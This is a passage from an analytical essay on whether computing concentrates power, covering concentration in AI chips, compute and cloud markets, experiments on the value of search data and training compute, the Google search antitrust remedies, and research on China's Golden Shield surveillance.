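The change in ownership also makes it harder to separate the effect of computing from ordinary institutional power. Here data made it worthwhile for companies to own trucks and employ drivers, so part of its effect on control came through property and employment. Comparing only companies with the same number of trucks and employees would miss that part.

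As with ERP and intranets, the effect of on-board computers in trucks depended on what they did. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard studied different types of these computers between 1987 and 1997. Features that improved drivers' incentives led companies shipping goods to use their own trucks more, while features that helped allocate trucks to loads led them to hire outside carriers more.

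### From officials to outsiders

All this evidence favours the reinforcement claim for relations inside organisations and between companies and their workers. City officials mostly gained where they were already strong, and the companies that could watch their drivers were already paying them. The evidence cannot rule out the distinctive-capacity claim, because none of the studies included people who received computers but had no authority. Observing such people is one way to distinguish the two claims.

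Kraemer and Dutton studied power inside local government, and they say their findings are only suggestive about its influence over the public. They point out that computerised utility billing has no obvious effect on whether the manager or the mayor wins an argument, but may well affect the government's control over residents. Suppose a city starts comparing water bills with housing records to find people who have taken in lodgers without permission. If every official kept the same influence over the others, the researchers would record no power shift, even though the city had gained power over those residents.

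There is some reason to expect reinforcement to apply even more strongly to outsiders. People who control an organisation shape its computers to suit themselves, and outsiders have less say in the design than the weakest council. But outsiders can escape in ways that subordinates cannot. A resident can vote against the mayor, and a customer can often buy from someone else, while a subordinate who wants to leave usually has to find a new job.

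The choice of organisations to study also affects the findings. City governments and manufacturing firms usually have somebody in charge before they buy their first computer, so studies of them will tend to find the same people in charge afterwards. New holders of power may come from outside the organisation. A researcher who studied what computers did to cafés like Ana's would probably have found the owners still in control of their kitchens, and would have left out the delivery company.

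## Measurements of who holds compute, data and cloud services

A food delivery company typically rents its servers from a cloud company. The cloud company buys chips from Nvidia, which has a Taiwanese manufacturer make them on Dutch machines. If new holders of power come from outside the organisations that use computers, the companies in this supply chain are obvious candidates. Analysts have measured the largest companies' share of each layer of the chain, but they have measured some layers far more carefully than others.

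### From chip-making machines to cloud services

The chip supply chain is most concentrated at its start. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, according to News Anyway's *The New Monopoly Question* (2026). TSMC in Taiwan makes over 90% of advanced chips, and SK Hynix in South Korea supplies 62% of the specialised memory that goes with them. Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?* takes these two figures from the market research firms TrendForce and Astute Group. They are second-hand and rough, and the memory figure may not last, since Samsung lost half its share of that market in a single year.

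Nvidia's share depends on what is counted. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts Nvidia at 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs) in 2023, a figure it takes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements. The research institute Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at a little over 60%, according to Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. Most of the difference comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google's are not GPUs, and until recently it did not sell them, so they count towards computing capacity but not towards the GPU market. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts how often AI research cites each maker's chips, and gives Nvidia about 91%. This count reflects the chips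 researchers use more than those used by the largest AI companies, which publish little about their hardware.

The usual figures for data-centre capacity come from Synergy Research Group, which tracks companies' sites and hardware purchases. By late 2025 hyperscalers ran 48% of the world's capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031*, and Synergy expects 67% by 2031. The share in data centres that ordinary companies run for themselves has fallen from 56% in 2018 to 32% now. These figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that mainly handle payroll and email, so 48% is not the hyperscalers' share of AI compute.

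Synergy also measures spending on cloud services. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon received 29% of it, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, or 62% together. The OECD puts the share of the three largest providers at 74% in 2023. Synergy and the OECD probably define the cloud market differently. A real fall of 12 points in two years seems unlikely, because Synergy's data show Microsoft and Google gaining share while Amazon lost it only gradually.

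### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns them. It first estimates total sales, mainly from chip makers' revenue and average prices, and then divides Nvidia's sales among buyers that rarely disclose what they bought.

Epoch AI estimates Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from analysts' estimates that Microsoft provided about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data-centre products, and Microsoft presumably bought no gaming cards, so its share of data-centre sales was 0.19 / 0.88, or a little over 21%.

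Epoch then checks these shares in two ways. Nvidia says that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, so their individual shares should add up to roughly that. The shares must also be consistent with the investment that companies report. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI work. Epoch therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

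Large buyers also pay 5% to 10% less for a server than smaller ones do, so their money buys more chips. If hyperscalers make half of all purchases and pay 10% less, they get

(1 − 0.5 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.06

times as many chips as the average price would suggest.

Finally, Epoch AI adds Google's and Amazon's own chips, converts everything into H100 equivalents by comparing the chips' peak speeds, and repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. It uses the median result as the estimate and the middle 90% of results as the range. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's own chips at almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

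The shares are probably more reliable than the counts. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks, every large buyer's count is too high, but the shares hardly change. Other errors don't cancel out this way. A chip's peak speed is an imperfect guide to how useful it is for a particular job. The figures also leave out chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch thinks there are far fewer of those than of Google's or Amazon's.

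### Two-thirds or 71%

Epoch AI gives different figures for the share of the world's AI compute controlled by the five largest owners, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle. A newsletter post puts the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, while a chart puts it at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63%. Epoch calls all five companies hyperscalers, although Meta has no cloud business.

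A correction probably explains most of the gap. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had counted about a million H100 equivalents too many because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of "Other" owners. If the five companies own 14 million H100 equivalents, for example, correcting the mistake lowers the world total from about 21 million to 20 million and raises their share from 67% to 70%. The timing also fits, since Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported "more than 60%" from Epoch's data five days before the correction. The 71% figure is therefore the better one.

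By Epoch's estimates, the three largest owners of AI compute hold less than two-thirds of it, although people sometimes claim that three companies own over two-thirds. Each of the four largest owners has at least 2.2 million H100 equivalents in Nvidia chips alone, or about 11% of the total. The four together hold 71%, so the top three hold at most 60%. The claim may have started as one about cloud services, where three companies do have a share of that size.

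### Owning, renting, using and refusing

OpenAI started the rush to buy AI chips, but at the end of 2025 it used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That May article also looked at Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, and concluded that all five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs the systems that choose advertisements and posts for people to see, or serves smaller AI companies. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a range for each developer:

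| Developer | Compute used in December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI's figure is based mainly on the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, which Epoch converts into an estimated number of chips. Google DeepMind's range is wide because Google says only that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, so outsiders have to guess how much of the other half goes to DeepMind.

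The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Whether that is less than half of those running at the end of 2025 depends on how quickly companies install the chips they buy. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the five developers used 51%.

Their share is also likely to grow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's total tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those rates would hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing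 by 4x per year*).

The organisation that uses compute is not always the one that owns it. SpaceX owns a data centre in Memphis called Colossus 1, which xAI equipped to train its own models. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, along with part of a second site, for up to 15 billion dollars a year. The rented chips therefore count towards SpaceX's total in a table of owners and Anthropic's in a table of users. Sometimes it is unclear who counts as the user. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and OpenAI has no operational control over those machines.

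None of these figures measures the ability to refuse, which is the closest of the four to power. SpaceX can decline to renew Anthropic's lease, but whether it could end the lease early depends on the contract. Nvidia could refuse to sell to SpaceX, and the American government can forbid Nvidia to sell to anyone, as it has done with sales of Nvidia's best chips to Chinese buyers. Smuggling makes even a government's refusal only partly effective. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, possibly more than all the Nvidia compute that China has bought officially since 2022.

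Refusing to serve a customer can also hurt the cloud company. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, and around half of the Nvidia compute that Oracle bought in the first nine months of 2025 seems to have gone to one site in Texas that serves OpenAI. If Oracle refused to serve OpenAI, it would have to find another customer for a quarter of a million H100 equivalents.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

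Competition authorities often measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. Squaring gives large companies disproportionate weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero.

With Synergy's cloud shares for the third quarter of 2025, the three largest companies contribute

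29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

The other 38% of the market adds little to the index. Google is nearly four times the size of Alibaba, the fourth-largest company, so no company outside the top three has much more than 3.5%. Together, these smaller companies can add at most about 3.5 × 38 = 133, so the index is between 1,410 and about 1,540.

Under American antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, is above 1,800. Cloud services fall below that on Synergy's figures. But if the three largest providers had 74% of the market, as in the OECD's figure, the index would be at least 1,825 even if they were all the same size. Whether the market is highly concentrated therefore depends on what we count as a cloud service.

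The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how concentrated a market is, but not how much power a company has over its customers. Suppose Ana runs a café in a town where one baker makes all the wedding cakes and ten payment companies each serve a tenth of the cafés. The market for wedding cakes scores 10,000 and the market for payments scores 1,000. But a couple can marry without a cake, while Ana may lose a week's takings if her payment company drops her and she has to wait for another to accept her. Her payment company therefore has more power over her than the baker has over the couples who buy cakes.

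A low score can also hide a shared supplier. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) points out that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip maker. If ten AI companies had equal shares and all rented from Amazon, their market would score 1,000, but Amazon could still shut them all down.

### Competition among models

The model layer looks the least like a monopoly. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. It places a developer on its "AI Economic Frontier" if nobody else offers a model of the same quality for less. The number of developers on the frontier has risen from two to eight in about three years, and a place there lasts only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

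A cheap, mediocre model can also be on this frontier, so having eight developers on it doesn't mean that all eight can match the best model.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a better measure of how long a leading company can keep a capability to itself. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones, slightly further than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A café owners' association that downloaded one would have roughly the capabilities leading companies had four months earlier. It would still need chips to run the model, and control of chips is more concentrated.

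The OECD therefore sees real competition between models but expects the risks to competition elsewhere in the supply chain to intensify. It worries about scarce chips and data, companies that favour their own products in the next layer of the chain, and developers that give only selected customers access to their best models. Competition could also end if the AI boom collapses. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant companies could then absorb their rivals, as happened with railroads.

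User data and distribution are much harder to measure. The OECD's brief discusses exclusive data deals and default settings that steer users to one service, but it doesn't give any company's share of either resource. Part of the problem is that several companies can hold copies of the same data and serve the same users, so their shares wouldn't add up to 100% the way shares of chips do. For example, OpenAI serves about a billion people, most of whom presumably also use Google.

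### Companies that spread across layers

A company with a moderate share of several layers of the AI supply chain may be harder to avoid than one with a large share of a single layer. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a study for the BIS, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) examined the 20 largest AI companies by market value and divided the supply chain into hardware, infrastructure, data, models and applications. They found from American companies' annual reports that the giants had expanded from a couple of layers in 2000 to three or more on average in recent years, according to Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026).

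The companies that nobody can replace, such as ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix, mostly stay within their own specialities. Amazon is active in most layers but has serious competitors in each. It has more opportunities than ASML to cause a customer difficulty, though ASML could do more damage with a single refusal to supply. The bulletin also found that AI giants make up 30% to 40% of stock market value in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but this share measures their wealth, which is an ordinary form of institutional power.

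Today's market shares may not last. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, depending on whether models become interchangeable and whether they stay expensive to build. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, they sell like generic medicines, and the money goes to companies that make applications. If they are interchangeable but expensive to build, a few very large companies sell them like crude oil. If they are cheap to build but different from one another, specialists lead in separate fields. A few large AI companies dominate, as investors seem to expect, only if models are both expensive to build and different from one another.

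The falling prices and brief leads that the OECD reports fit the crude-oil market fairly well, since entry is still very expensive. A widening gap between open-weight and closed models would point towards the last of the four markets. Gahntz thinks chip makers and owners of compute do well in all four, so a company's share of chips or data centres should predict its future position better than its share of users.

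### What high shares imply

Whether a 71% share gives its holders leverage depends on how much compute the customer needs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Owners outside the five largest had roughly 5.8 million, but that total included the holdings of Chinese companies, national projects and dozens of smaller cloud providers. The biggest of those providers, CoreWeave, had about 850,000, half of what OpenAI needed. On these figures alone, a company of OpenAI's size would find it very hard to do without the five largest owners. Ana's association might need eight chips, which it could rent from almost anyone.

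Whether the five can tell OpenAI what to do also depends on whether they act together, what their contracts allow and how much they would lose. Marciniak thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed. A high share is evidence for only one of these conditions, that the provider is hard to replace.

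Of these figures, the hyperscalers' discount on servers comes closest to measuring control, because it suggests that Nvidia accepts 5% to 10% less from them than from other customers. But supermarket chains get discounts from dairies in the same way, so this kind of control isn't specific to computing. Nvidia also invests in smaller cloud companies to keep a few large buyers from dominating its market.

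These shares are compatible with all three rival claims, because rich companies would own most of the chips under any of them. To tell the claims apart, we would need to know what the extra chips and data let their holders do, and what happens to customers when a supplier refuses to serve them.

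## Experiments on what extra data and compute buy

A delivery company with more customers than its rivals also collects more orders. It can use them to predict how long each kitchen takes, so the food arrives sooner, and faster food brings in more customers. If this goes on long enough, a small early lead becomes a permanent one, and a rival with equally good engineers never catches up. This is the usual reason for expecting whoever holds the most data to go on holding it. The argument is a chain:

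1. More users produce more data.
2. More data makes the product better.
3. A better product attracts more users.

The strength of the loop determines how much the company grows. Suppose the company gains 100 customers by luck, and their orders improve the service enough to attract another 20. Those 20 attract 4 more, and so on, until the company has gained 100 / (1 − 0.2) = 125 in total. If every 100 new customers attracted at least another 100, the company would keep growing until it had the whole market. Researchers can estimate the loop's strength by testing separately whether data improves a product and whether users move to a better one.

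### What kind of data helps

Two companies can both have "more data" in quite different ways. One may have sold the same products for longer, and the other may sell more products. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, compared these using Amazon's forecasts of how much of each product it would sell. Statistical theory suggests that the errors should shrink in proportion to

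1/√N + 1/√T

where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods for which each has been on sale, as Bajari and colleagues (2019) explain. Going from 25 periods to 100 would halve the second term, and halving it again would take 400.

Amazon's forecasts for a product improved as the product's sales history grew, though by less each time. Adding products to a category made almost no difference. Forecasts also improved over the years independently of both factors, which Bajari and colleagues attribute to better models. So a newcomer that sells a few products may forecast them as well as Amazon does once it has sold them for as long. We can't tell from the study whether having more customers helps, because it compared products and time periods.

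Old records may also lose their value. In 2008 an advisory group to the European Commission urged search engines to keep their logs for less time. Yahoo cut its limit from 13 months to 3 that December, and Microsoft's Bing cut its limit from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. If the older logs had been useful, search results should have got worse and people should have searched again more often. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) tested this with British browsing data, by measuring how much traffic went from each search engine straight to another search page. It compared Yahoo and Bing with the engines that had not changed their rules.

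The study found no detectable loss of accuracy. In the two-month comparison for Bing, the share of traffic going to an average search page fell by 0.05 percentage points, from a typical level of about 0.85%, and chance could easily explain a change that small. The six-month comparison is less reassuring because its margin of error includes a rise of about 0.23 points, roughly a quarter of the typical level.

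The kind of data the companies deleted matters more than the study's margin of error. They mostly removed details that could identify a user, such as the computer's address. Bing could presumably still count how many people had clicked on a link after typing "cheap flights", so the study is better evidence about the value of personal histories than of click counts.

Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, however, found from Yahoo's records that more data on each user helped the search engine learn faster from its users as a whole. In 2011 Yahoo went back to keeping logs for 18 months, saying it had to keep up with competitors. Chiou and Tucker disclose that Google has funded other research by Tucker.

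### Rare searches

A search engine sees some queries thousands of times a day and others hardly ever, so an average over all queries can hide a large advantage. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) separated common queries from rare ones with the help of Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020 they drew 5,000 queries from five levels of popularity. Cliqz answered each query 12 times with the same algorithm but different amounts of click data, from all it had down to a thousandth of that. Assessors then rated the results for 493 of the queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

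For popular queries, results stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data. By then they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, the results were much worse and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data.

A company with more users gets past the steep part of the curve on far more queries. A query that a small company's users type once a week might be typed a thousand times a week at a company with a thousand times as many users. This is consistent with Google's long-standing argument that extra data soon stops helping, which is right for any single popular query.

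The experiment could only take data away from Cliqz, so it doesn't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data. Shortly afterwards, Cliqz announced that it was closing. Klein and colleagues also describe an experiment in China, in which a smaller search engine stopped using the market leader's data for some of its users. Those users clicked on its search suggestions 4.6% less often. This experiment took a resource away, as a fair test would, but from the weaker company, and it measured clicks.

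### Paying people to leave Google

Better search results bring in more users, and so more data, only if people notice them and switch. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* with 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom used Google for most of their searches. A browser extension recorded what they did for about two months.

Some of the Google users had to choose a search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2% chose Bing, so the trouble of changing a setting did not explain why the rest stayed with Google. Others were offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. When those who had switched then had to choose again, without payment, 33% stayed with Bing. Most of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected.

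Another group was offered 10 dollars to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change back. Of the 81% who accepted, 60% were still using Bing after two weeks and 46% after two months. When those still using Bing were asked why, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

It is harder to tell whether people kept Bing because they had grown used to it or because they had discovered that they liked it. Of those who deliberately kept it, 57% reported that they had got used to it, which suggests habit. When Allcott and colleagues reworked their model to treat the effect as habit, the predicted market shares hardly changed. The evidence therefore shows what people did after trying Bing more clearly than why they did it.

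To test whether quality matters, the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people they had paid. These people noticed and rated Bing lower, but its share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, though the true effect could be anything from zero to about 9 points. According to the court that ruled against Google in an antitrust case, Google's internal experiments also suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

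Allcott and colleagues also used Bing's logs to estimate the value of click data. They followed 43,991 search terms that were new to the logs and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. Each doubling of searches raised the click rate by about half a percentage point. They estimate that having all of Google's click data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

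They then combined these results to simulate the American desktop market, counting only Google and Bing.

| Change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Google shares its click data with Bing | 88.9% |
| Chrome asks new users to choose a search engine | 87.6% |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% |
| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.0% |

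The feedback loop is very weak in this model. It strengthens the effect of the other changes by about 1%, so a company that would otherwise gain 100 users would gain about 101. Defaults matter a great deal, partly because people forget to change them and partly because people who never try Bing never find out that they might like it. But most people prefer Google, so making Bing the default everywhere would leave many with an engine they didn't want, at a cost equivalent to 73 dollars per user a year.

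Allcott and colleagues call the data-sharing estimate speculative. It is based on new search terms and assumes that the same pattern holds for terms with far more searches than any they observed. Several of the researchers have worked for Microsoft Research and one has consulted for Google in litigation, so the group has ties to both companies.

The simulation also leaves out a slower version of the feedback claim, which Klein and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work. A small company with little data has to spend more on each improvement, and a dominant company can copy the improvement cheaply. Investors who foresee this won't fund the small company, so the dominant one has less need to improve. Sharing data might change what companies invest in over ten years even if no users switched in the first year, and a two-month experiment could not detect that change.

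### What ten times the compute buys

The returns to compute are easier to measure, because researchers can train the same kind of model at many different sizes. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. DeepMind estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

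DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. According to the formula, the part of its loss that more compute could reduce was

0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 0.247

The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so ten times the compute pays for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. The reducible loss becomes

0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 0.175

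which is 29% lower. The total loss goes from 1.94 to 1.86, a fall of less than 4%. Halving the reducible loss would take about a hundred times the compute. A company that had the chips but no more text, and spent everything on a larger model, would remove only 18% of it, so a shortage of data can waste a good deal of compute.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a chart and found that DeepMind's published formula fitted it poorly. By their corrected figures, ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute. Extra compute therefore reduces loss somewhat more than DeepMind's formula implied, but the returns still diminish.

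A small fall in loss can still bring a large gain on a particular task. Suppose an AI system has to get 300 steps right to prepare a company's accounts, and it makes a mistake on 1% of steps. It finishes without a mistake 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time. If ten times the compute cuts its mistakes by 29%, in line with the reducible loss, it succeeds 12% of the time, and another tenfold increase raises that to 22%. Real errors don't follow loss so neatly, and some systems can catch their own mistakes. But *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) supports the general point by showing that apparently sudden jumps in ability often come from scoring a steady improvement as all-or-nothing.

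The advantage of extra compute therefore depends on the task. If Ana's café owners' association wants to summarise its members' orders, a modest model may already do this almost perfectly, and a company with a thousand times as many chips could hardly do better. The company's advantage would be greatest on long jobs that the association's model nearly always fails.

### Better methods and more computing per answer

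The 2022 formula holds the training method fixed, but methods improve. If a new method needs only a tenth of the compute, an organisation with a tenth of the leader's chips can do what the leader did before, although the leader can usually adopt the method too. By an earlier estimate, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which would suggest that any given stock of chips gives only a short-lived advantage.

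*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that small organisations gained much less from better methods than large ones did. The researchers tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates for others from earlier research, but together these accounted for less than a 100-fold saving in compute. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind current language models, which saves proportionally more compute in larger models. Better methods may therefore have widened the gap between organisations with many chips and those with few.

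Small organisations can still download open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by only a few months. But newer systems also use extra compute when they answer a question, so an organisation with more chips can get better answers from the same model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that one of its models solved 71% of the problems from a mathematics competition when it tried each once, and 86.7% when it tried each 64 times and gave its most common answer. The returns diminish here too, since 64 times the compute added about 16 percentage points. Taking the most common answer also only works for questions where answers can be compared.

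For a lasting advantage, this makes the number of chips an organisation can run more important and its past training less so.

### Making Google share its data

A court has ordered Google to give some rivals a one-time snapshot of its search data, which is close to the data-sharing experiment that Allcott and colleagues simulated. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search through deals that made it the default on smartphones, for which it paid more than 20 billion dollars a year, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying to be the default as long as the deals come up for bidding every year.

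The order covers Google's web index and records of what people searched for and clicked on, according to Sharma (2026) in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*. Rivals may also license Google's search results and show them to their own users, for up to 40% of queries in the first year and a smaller share later.

These remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. By late May Google had not yet had to hand over any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies would qualify, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Google has asked an appeals court to overturn the ruling, and it wants AI companies such as OpenAI excluded from receiving data even if the ruling stands. Mehta declined for now to suspend the order, since any sharing was at least months away. The government must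 give the court 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and Google can then ask again for a suspension.

The authorities are appealing too, to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In November a technical committee advised that AI companies could receive Google's search results in a form that prevents "grounding", which means using those results to support a model's answers (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, 2026). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

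If the data is shared, the outcome will test Allcott and colleagues' prediction that sharing click data alone barely affects market shares. Klein and colleagues expect rivals' results for rare queries to improve, and they think sharing is probably necessary for more competition but not sufficient. Both could be right if users don't notice the improvement.

But the remedy has serious faults as an experiment. Rivals will receive data and search results while the rules on default contracts also change, so it will be hard to tell which change mattered. A single snapshot of data goes out of date, so a disappointing result might only show that old clicks help little with searches about recent news. The recipients will also be companies that applied and qualified. If OpenAI is among them and takes users from Google, its money and existing users might explain the gain just as well as the data does.

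In July 2026 the European Commission specified which search data Google must share with rivals in Europe, including AI services that search the web, after finding that restrictive terms had put competitors off an earlier arrangement. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed against this decision as well. If European rivals got the data well before American ones, researchers could compare how the two markets changed.

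### From a better product to control

Accurate forecasts, good search results and low loss are forms of *power to*. Market share is closer to *power over*, because a delivery company that brings Ana most of her orders can threaten her more effectively than one that brings her a few. But the data and scaling studies did not measure whether a company with more data or more chips could get anyone to act against their wishes.

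On the narrower question of market share, the evidence on click data counts somewhat against the distinctive-capacity claim. In the simulation, a weaker company that receives the leader's data gains almost no market share. That result is consistent with both the reinforcement claim and the no-effect claim. These studies can't distinguish between the two because nobody tested whether the data strengthens Google's hold over the people and businesses that already depend on it.

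Changing the default comes nearest to control in Dahl's sense. Nearly half of the people who accepted 10 dollars to use Bing for two days were still using it two months later, and hardly any of them would have been using it otherwise. But whoever sets the default has this influence, and Google gets to set it largely by owning a browser and paying Apple, which is ordinary institutional power.

*An engine not a camera* (2024) measures a search engine's influence more directly. It defines a platform's "performative power" as how far its algorithm can change what users do, and measures how reordering search results changes the chance of a click. This is close to Dahl's subtraction, but the study doesn't vary how much data the search engine has. Klein and colleagues varied the data across 12 levels but measured only the quality of the results. Combining the two designs would show whether a search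 engine can steer people better with all of its data than with a tenth of it.

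## Natural experiments on state surveillance

If records give their holder power over people, the effect should be easiest to see where a government collects them. A search company wants clicks, but a police force may want people to stay at home on the day of a march. Researchers can't choose at random which towns a government watches, but governments have often installed surveillance in some places years before others. The places that got it later give some idea of what would have happened without it.

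### Comparing places that got surveillance early

Suppose the police in Northtown get cameras in 2012. They arrested 10 activists the year before and arrest 16 the year after. A national crackdown may account for some of the rise. Southtown, which got no cameras, went from 8 arrests to 11 over the same period, so the estimated effect of the cameras is

(16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3 arrests

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Because it compares changes, it doesn't matter if Northtown always had more activists or a stricter police chief. But it assumes that without the cameras, arrests would have risen by 3 in both towns. That assumption fails if Northtown got its cameras because the police expected trouble. Researchers usually check whether arrests in the two towns changed by similar amounts before the cameras were installed, which makes the assumption more believable but can't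 prove it.

The result resembles D, the control that computing adds when money and legal authority stay the same, because both towns have the same laws and the same kind of police. But the state holds the records in both towns, so the comparison can't show what cameras would do for anyone else.

### Golden Shield

In 1998, China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project, a national digital surveillance system. The first phase introduced population databases, internet monitoring tools, and identity checks in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. The second added street cameras. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) books a train to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

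*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that surveillance changes how a dictatorship spends its money. A ruler who can't tell which citizens are ready to protest has to keep everybody fairly content. One who can identify them can lock up a few people and spend less on the rest. Suppose a town of 1,000 people contains 10 determined opponents. Keeping the town quiet with welfare costs 100 a head, or 100,000 in total, and each arrest costs 5,000. If only one name in ten on the police list is right, catching all 10 opponents takes 100 arrests and costs 500,000, so welfare is cheaper. With a perfect list, the police make only 10 arrests, which cost 50,000. In this example, repression is cheaper than welfare once more than half the names are right.

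Xu tested the argument with records from about 2,860 Chinese counties, which average about half a million residents. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had apparently completed the first phase by 2005, while some 280 had not. Over the next two years, counties in the early prefectures spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than expected from the comparison with the other counties. Another method, which allows for the previous year's spending, put the difference at 3.6%. Xu treats these figures as upper and lower limits. He identified the early prefectures from a list of police bureaus that the ministry had praised for their work on the project, so these prefectures may also have had unusually ambitious police chiefs who were good at getting money.

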